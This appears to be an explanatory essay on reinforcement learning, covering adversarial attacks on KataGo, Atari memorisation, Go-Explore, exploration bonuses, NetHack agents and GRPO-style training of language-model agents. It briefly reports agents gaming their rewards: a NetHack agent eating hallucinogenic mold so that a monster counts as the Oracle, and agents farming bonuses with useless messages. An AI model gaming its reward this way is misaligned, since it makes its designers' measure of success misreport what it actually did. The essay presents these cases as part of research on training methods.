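Theorists have proved similar lower bounds for problems whose optimal action values are exactly linear in the features. The data required can still grow exponentially with the number of features or the length of the episode. Efficient learning needs further structure, such as transition probabilities that also depend linearly on the features.

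Backgammon is much easier to learn than this game. Every finished game produces a result, and Tesauro notes that the dice make the true value a smooth function of the position, so moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. A program that learns that a position is losing can therefore infer something about similar positions. He expected deterministic games such as chess to be harder, because the true value of a position is a win, a loss or a draw and can change abruptly between similar positions.

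### Losing at Go to an opponent that amateurs can beat

Tesauro also worried that in games without dice, a program that learns by playing itself might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound within that part. In backgammon, the dice force the learner into varied positions. Go has no dice and about 10¹⁷² possible states, yet programs trained mainly by self-play became far stronger than any human.

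Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such programs can still have serious blind spots. They trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by having it play against a fixed copy. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then allows it to capture. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72 percent of games. The attack also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

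KataGo's features evidently worked well in ordinary positions but gave badly wrong values in positions with such rings, which probably seldom arise in normal play between strong opponents. To correct this, KataGo's developer used resets to make these positions recur more often in training. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the training games started from them, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

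Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence, it won 92 percent of games with only a slight variation on the old trick. A different adversary won 56 percent of games against a stronger version of KataGo from May 2024, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a new attack that didn't involve rings.

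For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against when it searched enough. A new attacker, trained with under 5 percent of the defender's computation, then beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting, again by capturing a ring. The attacks differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People can defend against all the variants about equally easily, but learning to resist some of them did not reliably help the network resist the next.

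The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since a program rarely has to leave familiar positions when its opponent has the same strength and habits.

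## Atari and NetHack: exploring worlds that repeat and worlds that do not

In Go, the positions that recur depend largely on the players' habits, but a video game's designer controls much of what repeats. The designer can start every attempt on the same screen or have the software generate a new level each time.

The best-known test with a repeating world is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs about 60 games from the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the console had no source of randomness and the ALE added none. Each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves and ignoring the screen.

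Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, whose state is the whole history of the episode, including every action and observation. In most environments this would work badly because, as with the running clock in the corridor, no state would ever occur twice. In the ALE, the agent can repeat a whole history as often as it likes, so a single try shows exactly what an action does. The Brute follows the best sequence it has found and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

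In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. To stop agents from succeeding this way, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions". At every time step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action that must each happen on time now works about once in 300 attempts (0.75²⁰). The table compares the Brute's average scores after 50 million frames with those of a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a lookup table.

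| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

DQN's performance barely drops because it chooses each action from what is on the screen and can correct for a late move. An older remedy, starting each game with a random number of do-nothing actions, works less well because the game is deterministic from there on, so methods like the Brute still score well.

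Sticky actions rule out only the crudest memorisation. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues object in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that Atari agents still "perpetually encounter near-identical states", so a high score doesn't show whether an agent has learned a skill or roughly memorised a route.

### Going back before exploring

Exact repetition can also help an agent explore. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach the key that gives the first reward. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. DQN explored by sometimes taking random actions, and it never found a reward to learn from.

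In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier algorithms explore poorly because they lose track of promising places they have reached and because their random actions keep them from getting back. If a room lies 100 exact moves away and 5 percent of the agent's actions are random, the agent makes the trip without a random action only about 0.6 percent of the time.

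Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of states it has reached and the sequence of actions that led to each. It picks a state from the archive, favouring promising ones, and loads a saved copy of the simulator at that point. From there it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction. It adds any new states it finds to the archive and picks again. Loading a saved copy can reset the agent to any point it has reached, much like the resets that "exploring starts" requires.

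A game has too many states to store them all, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells by shrinking each frame to a small, coarse greyscale image. The archive would fill with near-duplicates if every frame had its own cell, and no frame would count as new if they all shared one. The program therefore adjusts the coarseness as it runs to get close to a set number of cells, with frames spread evenly among them. Go-Explore uses this state abstraction only to choose where to explore from. The archive keeps one exact state for each cell, so a bad grouping may hide a place worth exploring but can't mix up the results of different states.

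The search produces a list of actions as brittle as the Brute's. In a second stage, Go-Explore uses its best sequences as demonstrations to train a neural-network policy with sticky actions switched on. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by the player's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The limit of 400,000 frames per game kept that average from being higher.

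Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by playing the game along the best route found so far. With cells based on room, position, level and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points, far less than the version with saved states but more than eight times the earlier best. Saved states are therefore useful here but not necessary, although even this version relies on the game restarting in the same place with the same rooms.

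### A new level every episode

In NetHack, a 1987 game, the rooms are different every time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the player crosses a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters and traps, managing health and hunger, to find an amulet at the bottom. MiniHack is a collection of smaller tasks built from the same game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simpler arcade-style games whose software generates each level's layout and the positions of the things in it.

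Researchers describe such games as contextual Markov decision processes. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines one by adding a context c to the ordinary MDP. At the start of each episode, the environment draws c at random and then draws a starting state that depends on c. The context stays fixed throughout the episode and affects the probabilities of the next state. The agent's goal is a single policy with the highest expected return averaged over all contexts. An Atari game has only one context, while in NetHack the context is the random seed that generates the dungeon, and practically unlimited seeds are available.

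A full description of the state has to include the context, because the same move from the same square can lead to treasure in one dungeon and into lava in another. An agent can walk back to an earlier square within an episode, but once the episode ends, it will almost certainly never see that dungeon or any of its states again.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

Many methods encourage exploration by paying the agent a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. The standard bonus for a state s that the agent has visited N(s) times is

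bonus = 1 / √N(s)

The bonus is 1 for the first visit to a state, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The typical error of an average shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus is large where the agent's estimates are still poor. The agent learns from the game's reward plus some multiple of the bonus.

The count can run over all of training, which gives a global bonus, or restart with each episode, which gives an episodic one. Three earlier methods for generated levels, RIDE, AGAC and NovelD, all included an episodic count, though their designers had treated it as a minor addition. When Henaff and colleagues removed it, all three failed to learn in the simple grid worlds they had previously solved.

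Counting visits stops working when every observation is new, because every count is then 1. The agent gets the same bonus for standing still as for finding a new room. The standard form of NovelD gives a bonus only for observations that are new in the current episode, and it performed poorly on MiniHack because the turn counter there makes every observation new. Henaff and colleagues expect the same problem outside games. A household robot's camera might pick up a clock, a television or trees moving outside the window, any of which could make every image unique.

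A designer can get around this by counting something simpler than the full observation. When Henaff and colleagues had NovelD count only the agent's position, it learned to get through a series of rooms but failed the Freeze task, which required using a magical object. When it counted only the game's text messages, it learned Freeze but failed to get through the rooms. Success could also depend on trivial details of the task. If the doors between rooms were already open, the message "the door opens" no longer appeared, and the version that counted messages could fail completely.

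### Measuring novelty with learned features

Henaff and colleagues' method, Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses (E3B), learns its features and measures how different a new state is from earlier ones, so it doesn't need states to repeat exactly.

The features come from a prediction task. One neural network, φ, turns each observation into a list of typically 256 to 1,024 numbers. Another network takes the lists for two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts both networks to make the true action more probable. The turn counter goes up whatever the agent does, so φ can discard it without making the prediction worse. The agent's position does help, because a step to the left changes it differently from a step to the right.

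During each episode, the program combines the features of all the states so far into a matrix:

Cₜ₋₁ = λI + φ(s₁)φ(s₁)ᵀ + φ(s₂)φ(s₂)ᵀ + … + φ(sₜ₋₁)φ(sₜ₋₁)ᵀ

Each product φφᵀ is a square table of every feature multiplied by every other. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number (0.1 in MiniHack) that ensures C has an inverse. If the features average about zero, C is essentially their covariance matrix, without the usual division by the number of observations. It records how much of the agent's experience lies in each direction of feature space. The bonus for the next state is

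b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ Cₜ₋₁⁻¹ φ(sₜ)

The inverse makes the bonus small in directions the agent has already covered and large in others. States with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse, which gives the method its name. The agent trains on the game's reward plus the bonus multiplied by a constant β. C returns to λI at the start of the next episode.

Suppose there are only two features, and an agent has made nine observations with features (1, 0). The diagonal entries of C are then 9.1 and 0.1. Another observation with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/9.1, or about 0.11. An observation with features (1, 0.02) is new, but its bonus is also about 0.11 because it is so close to the others. A state with features (0, 1) gets a bonus of 1/0.1 = 10 on the first visit and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, on the second. If every state had its own feature, as in a lookup table, the bonus would be about 1/N after N earlier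 visits. Counting is therefore a special case of E3B, although this bonus falls faster than 1/√N.

Henaff and colleagues compared E3B with earlier methods on 16 MiniHack tasks with rare rewards, training each for 50 million steps. E3B did clearly better overall than every other method. NovelD with position counts did very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed all seven tasks that required skills such as using magical objects. NovelD with message counts did well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation. E3B did well on both kinds without any change. It did significantly worse when Henaff and colleagues replaced its learned features with random ones or stopped resetting its matrix between episodes.

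All the methods failed on the skill tasks when the agent had the game's full set of 78 actions. Many of these actions are useless but still produce a distinctive message, such as a note that there is no shopkeeper to pay. Each message identifies the action the agent took, so E3B's features probably keep it, and the agent can collect bonuses by producing one message after another. Henaff and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only the actions each task needed. E3B still depended on human knowledge of these tasks, though less than the position and message counts did.

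### When to carry novelty over between episodes

An agent using E3B treats every room as new at the start of each episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested when this helps. In one MiniHack task, where the agent has to cross several rooms with lava walls to reach a goal, they used simple position counts and varied how many maps the agent might face in training. The table gives the average reward.

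| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When there is only one map, a global count steadily pushes the agent into places it hasn't tried. But if there are many maps, visits to the top left corner of one reduce the bonus for that corner in all the others, including any that have their goal there.

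Episodic bonuses have the opposite weakness. Suppose a map that never changes has ten corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and the agent has time for one corridor per episode. All ten give the same episodic bonus every time, so the agent may settle on any of them, with a one in ten chance of picking the right one. A global bonus shrinks in each corridor as the agent revisits it, so the agent moves on until it finds the reward. On a MiniHack map with dead ends, the global bonus averaged 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with large differences between runs.

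The global bonus can outperform the episodic bonus even with unlimited maps. When Henaff and colleagues counted messages instead of positions on the lava task, the global bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.59. A message that a door has opened means progress on every map, whereas a given position can be next to the goal on one map and a dead end on another. They conclude that a global bonus works when the same features lead to high value in every episode, and an episodic bonus works better when the valuable features change.

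A designer can apply this rule only if they know roughly what the solution looks like, so Henaff and colleagues also tried multiplying the two bonuses. The product scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on all four of their test cases. With learned features, it almost matched the global bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where E3B alone did badly. In Habitat, a simulator of real building interiors, the product beat the global bonuses but did worse than E3B.

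### How many levels an agent needs

An agent that explores its training levels thoroughly may still fail on a new one. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. They trained agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on levels they hadn't seen. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on the new levels than on the old ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

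The best agent had an unlimited supply of levels and played about two million, nearly all of them once. In the same number of steps, an agent with 100 levels would play each one roughly 20,000 times. That much repetition lets an agent memorise the levels, which doesn't help it on a new one. Every level still has obstacles and a coin at the far end, so an agent that never sees the same level twice gets plenty of practice with the features that matter.

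Procgen extended the test to 16 games and up to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The number depends on how much levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds.

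Cobbe and colleagues also imitated Atari by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which agents advanced only after completing the current level. The agents got through the first several levels in most games, but tests on the same games with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

### Why an unseen level hides information

A shortage of training levels also changes the kind of problem the agent faces. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure and find the otters 95 percent of the time, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. During training, the robot can learn to read every map it gets, so following the map works better in every training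 zoo. If it then reads only 80 percent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better, although this was never the best choice in training.

Several ways of reading maps can fit all the training zoos but disagree about a new one, so the robot can't tell which is right, even though the new zoo's map shows where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observed MDP, a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. They assign a probability to each environment that is consistent with the training data. At the start of each test episode, the process draws one of these environments according to those probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. They prove that a policy's expected return in this imaginary process equals its expected return at test time, as long as the agent's probabilities before training were right.

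In their guessing game, an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, based on the agent's training, a new picture has a 70 percent chance of showing a T-shirt and a 30 percent chance of showing a coat. A standard algorithm learns one fixed answer for each picture, because that is optimal when the label is certain. An agent trained this way guesses "T-shirt" every time, and if the game allows 20 guesses, it loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch to "coat" if "T-shirt" is wrong, and loses 0.3 points on average.

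An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. Here that means guessing "T-shirt" about 60 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 0.9 points if the number of guesses is unlimited. Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with real pictures of clothing and found that DQN repeated its wrong guesses. Versions that guessed at random after a mistake, or ruled out labels one by one, did better on new pictures, although all three did equally well in training. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes the same failure in mazes, where an agent keeps walking into the same wall.

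The best policy for an unseen level may therefore need memory even when the screen shows everything. Calculating that policy exactly is rarely possible, so Ghosh and colleagues tried a rough approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy, which discourages behaviour that works on only a few levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm got worse at new mazes during training and ended up performing below its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

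### Winning at NetHack

NetHack is much harder than these tasks, and progress in it is hard to measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language-model agents on the game, reports a separate measure of progress because the in-game score doesn't always reflect how close a player is to winning. Rewards for smaller goals can also mislead. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random. The environment recorded a success when a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, because the designers had assumed that this recurring symbol would still mean the Oracle.

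A program called BotHack won NetHack in 2014, according to the prediction-market page *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack*. It relied on "pudding farming", a repetitive trick for collecting every item it needed. Later versions of the game have blocked this trick.

Language models were still struggling with NetHack in January 2026. On September 21, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack 3.6.7 after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The model wrote its own software for playing the game and kept its notes in files. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (2026) that their company, Antithesis, had also won.

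*PRO-LONG* (2026) tested coding agents on NetHack and found that they did significantly better with a full log of their play than without one. The log lets an agent look up what it has already learned about the current dungeon, which is the kind of memory an agent needs if Ghosh and colleagues are right.

Agents that start with no knowledge still need a huge amount of practice. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained an agent from scratch on Craftax, another game with dungeon levels, and the agent reached 71 percent of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. GPT-6 Astra can't have learned NetHack from two failed games. Kenny notes that models could already explain NetHack's rules and dangers very well, and that the hard part was applying this knowledge during play.

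## Language-model agents: restarting the same task many times

Most of the knowledge a language model uses to play NetHack comes from its training. That training often includes reinforcement learning, in which developers can give the model the same task many times from exactly the same starting point.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When it answers a mathematics question, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Once two attempts differ by a single token, they almost never share a state again, just as the Brute's histories would never recur in a less predictable game. But developers can restart from the question as often as they like, because they only have to send the model the same text.

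### Scoring attempts against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes use of this one recurring state. The model attempts a question several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

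Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct and get a reward of 1, while six are wrong and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the other six less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the policy. (These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the group size of eight. Dividing by seven gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

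The algorithm uses the group's mean reward as an estimate of the expected reward for this question. A correct answer has a positive advantage only if some other attempts fail. With a single attempt, the reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The advantages are also zero when all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong. The standard deviation is then zero too, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that the formula needs a small added constant to avoid dividing by zero.

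With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from tasks that it sometimes, but not always, solves. If it has a 1 percent chance of solving a question, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success, and it learns nothing from them. If it has a 50 percent chance, fewer than 1 percent of groups all succeed or all fail. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones until it has enough.

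*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With one success in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the differences between attempts, whereas with four successes it only doubles them. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division to avoid this extra weighting.

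An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. This prediction replaces the group mean, so PPO can learn from a single attempt at a question. The critic can predict the reward because it generalises from other questions, much as TD-Gammon could value a position it had never seen.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring GRPO to PPO. First, PPO needs a critic, which is usually about as large as the model being trained and so takes a lot of memory and computation. Second, the critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when a model reasons at length and may later contradict what it wrote at the start. In the paper's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with a common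 default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less memory and computation and is easier to set up, though it needs more attempts at each question.

### Repeated states inside the attempts

An agent that acts in an environment presents a harder problem. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, a language model must do tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and an attempt can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.1 million products, the model must find and buy an item that fits a description. The reward often comes only at the end, and GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If the agent searches three wrong cupboards before finding the object, GRPO reinforces those searches as much as the successful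 one.

One could restart the agent from every state along the way and try several actions there, as "exploring starts" would. With 50 steps and eight tries at each, a single attempt would need up to 400 extra continuations. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less computation. Attempts that begin from the same state often pass through the same later states too, so the data may already contain comparisons between actions taken there.

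GiGPO begins like GRPO, with eight attempts from the same start and an advantage for each whole attempt. The program then lists every distinct environment state that occurred in any of the eight. These are called anchor states. In WebShop, one could be a particular page of search results. States can recur because the program compares only the environment and ignores the reasoning the model wrote on its way there.

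For each anchor state, the program groups all the actions that the agent took there, including those from repeated visits within one attempt. The step-level advantage of each action is the discounted return that followed it minus the group's mean return, optionally divided by the group's standard deviation. The final advantage of a step is the advantage of the whole attempt plus the step-level advantage times a weight, which Feng and colleagues set to 1.

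The paper illustrates this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is the wrong one, goes back to the results, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks "Next Page" from the same results and never finds the product. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and buying takes one click after opening the right item. The three actions then compare as follows.

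| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open first item | 0.9 | +0.357 |
| Open second item | 0.729 | +0.186 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.543 |

The ranking is right, whereas GRPO would give the first two actions the same advantage because they belong to the same successful attempt. But the wrong item still ranks above average because its return includes the agent's recovery from the mistake. Without discounting, the right and wrong items would both have a return of 1 and rank equally.

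### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
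| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without dividing | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by between 7 and 14 points. It also beat PPO in every comparison. PPO did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model, so a learned critic isn't always the worse choice. Removing either the step-level advantage or the whole-attempt advantage lowered performance considerably. Finding the repeated states and computing the step-level advantages took about half a second of each roughly six-minute training iteration.

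The method works here because states recur often in these environments. In ALFWorld, groups with only one visit never made up more than 35 percent of all groups during training. Feng and colleagues conclude that over 65 percent of states recur across attempts, but a group also grows when a single attempt returns to the same state, so the figure includes repeats within an attempt as well as across attempts.

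At iteration 10, about 22 percent of the groups contained ten or more visits. Because there were eight attempts, at least one attempt must have returned to each of those states. Feng and colleagues attribute this to invalid actions and loops. By iteration 75, the share had fallen to about 15 percent. By iteration 140, most groups had between six and eight visits, roughly one per attempt, and the agent was completing more than 80 percent of its tasks.

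The later groups are more uniform but may be less informative. If all eight attempts take the same action in a state, the learner sees that state eight times but can't compare different actions there. Any differences between the returns then come from what happened afterwards.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GiGPO depends on recognising identical states, which noise or small differences may make hard in complex environments. If a web page displayed the current time, for example, no two states would match. Every group would then contain one visit, every step-level advantage would be zero, and GiGPO would reduce to GRPO. They consider this a safeguard because GRPO still works, and they suggest matching similar states instead of requiring identical ones.

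### Matching too loosely or too strictly

Looser matching finds more repeats, but some of them are false. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent has to put two rolls of toilet paper in a drawer. In two attempts, the agent reached the same countertop with its hands empty and no rolls in the drawer. In one of them, it had already found a roll and moved it somewhere else. The two visits are the same under a coarse description of the state, although the agent had made different amounts of progress.

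Suppose agents that have already found a roll usually walk from the countertop to the toilet, and they succeed three times in four. Agents that have found nothing usually open a cabinet, and they succeed once in four. Comparing the two actions without accounting for progress makes walking to the toilet look much better, even though the earlier find may explain the whole difference. This is the same aliasing problem as in the two rooms with buttons, and more attempts wouldn't fix it.

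Exact matching avoids this but leaves little to compare. Zhang and colleagues counted usable comparisons in saved batches of training data. A comparison was usable if two attempts took different actions in matching situations and other attempts had also tried both actions there. In 256 attempts at 32 WebShop tasks by the 1.5B model, exact matching found 2 such comparisons and coarse matching found 19. In 384 attempts by the 7B model, the numbers were 14 and 79. But in ALFWorld, exact matching found slightly more comparisons than coarse matching for the 1.5B model (143 against 133).

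In October 2026, they published MCGPO, a method meant to combine the benefits of both. It describes each decision by a summary of the current state and a list of what the agent has achieved so far. In ALFWorld, the list records whether the agent has found the target object, cleaned or heated it if necessary, and put it in place. Two decisions can match only if their lists agree.

The program first looks for an exact match, which in WebShop means the same page, search query, product and selected options. If the exact match doesn't provide evidence about both actions, the program tries a coarser match, which ignores the query and the product's identity but includes a rough measure of how well the product fits the request. Both kinds of match include the list of achievements.

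MCGPO splits the eight attempts into two halves of four to decide which of two actions is better. It takes the pair of actions from one half and compares their success rates in the other, so an attempt that succeeded by luck can't serve as evidence for its own actions. The halves then swap roles.

Each comparison gets a weight:

weight = difference in success rate × n/(n + 2) × match factor

n is the number of attempts that took the less common action, and the match factor is 1 for an exact match and 0.7 for a coarse one. If one attempt took the first action and succeeded, and another took the second and failed, a coarse match gives a weight of 1 × 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.23. With two attempts per action and an exact match, the weight would be 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the better action relative to the other, in proportion to the weight.

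Even with coarse matching, the comparisons are rare. In three WebShop training runs with the 1.5B model, about 96,000 attempts produced 1,990 comparisons, or one for every 48 attempts. About 91 percent came from coarse matches, and in 78 percent a single attempt was the only evidence for the less common action. The number of comparisons per update also fell during training, from about 4 to about 2. The evidence was still fairly good. When one of the two original attempts succeeded and the other failed, MCGPO preferred the action from the successful attempt about 90 percent of the time.

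Zhang and colleagues added these comparisons to GraphGPO, an earlier method that combines all attempts into one map of states and scores each step by how close it brings the agent to success. With the Qwen2.5 models, MCGPO improved on GraphGPO by 1.0 and 1.5 points in ALFWorld and by 1.1 and 0.5 points in WebShop. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each. With the newer Qwen3 models, the success rate in WebShop rose from 78.2 to 82.1 percent for the 4B model and from 79.7 to 84.8 percent for the 8B model, and MCGPO did better in all six pairs of runs.

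Part of the WebShop gain comes from extra information. During training, MCGPO uses the site's scoring program to check how well a product fits before the agent buys it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GraphGPO the same information as additional rewards, MCGPO's lead shrank to 2.3 points for the 4B model and 2.7 for the 8B model.

MCGPO's success rate fell by 4 to 10 points when it matched decisions by state alone, and by about as much when it matched them by achievements alone. Both versions did worse than plain GraphGPO in all four Qwen2.5 settings, so adding comparisons between situations that weren't really alike was apparently worse than adding none.

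### Similar states and shared continuations

*STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes up the suggestion of matching by similarity, but only where the environment's response is free text. There, it puts each step into the group it most resembles. It still requires an exact match when observations have a fixed structure. STAPO uses the groups mainly to find steps where the model was unusually certain or uncertain compared with other visits to the same state. These steps tended to have poor returns, and the model seemed to attend less to its goal and its earlier actions, so STAPO rewards it for making more use of them.

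With the 1.5B model, STAPO completed 92.2 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 69.0 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7 and 65.0 percent for GiGPO. Because STAPO changes both the grouping and the training objective, these scores don't show how much similarity matching helps.

A third approach extracts more information from the existing matches. Suppose one attempt goes from the kitchen to the hallway and then fails, while another goes from the bedroom to the same hallway and succeeds. GiGPO gives the step out of the kitchen a return of 0 because that attempt failed. But the other attempt succeeded from the same hallway, so leaving the kitchen may have been a good move.

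Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They merge the eight attempts wherever they share a state and count how often each action led to each next state. They then solve for values that make each state's value the discounted average of what followed it. With a discount factor of 0.98 and one success in two visits, the hallway has a value of 0.49 and the step out of the kitchen about 0.48. This method averages over the actions the agent took, whereas Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action next.

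In the paper's own runs with the 1.5B model, the method completed 96.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.3 percent for GiGPO and 77.7 percent for GRPO. A version in which each visit counted only the outcome of its own attempt completed 93.0 percent, so passing values between attempts accounts for about three percentage points. Early in training, passing values between attempts also raised the share of eligible visits that could draw on all eight attempts from 13 to 62 percent.

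The calculation takes a fraction of a second but still relies on recognising shared states. If the attempts share only their starting state, nothing connects their later steps. If the matching rule treats two different hallways as the same state, the error spreads to every state that leads to them.

### Which tasks can start again

These methods all assume that someone can return the environment to the same state eight times or more. Mathematics is the easiest case, since the question is the whole starting state. Programming is nearly as easy if the agent works in a container, an isolated package that holds a program with its files and settings. The developers can start a fresh copy for each attempt, and an agent that deletes the wrong file damages only its own copy. A restart is less exact if the program depends on an outside service or today's date.

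ALFWorld and WebShop can restart the same task because they are simulations. On a live shopping site, prices and stock change between attempts, the site may remember the customer, and each attempt to buy an item could place another real order. A saved copy of the site avoids these problems, but only for the pages and responses that someone has copied.

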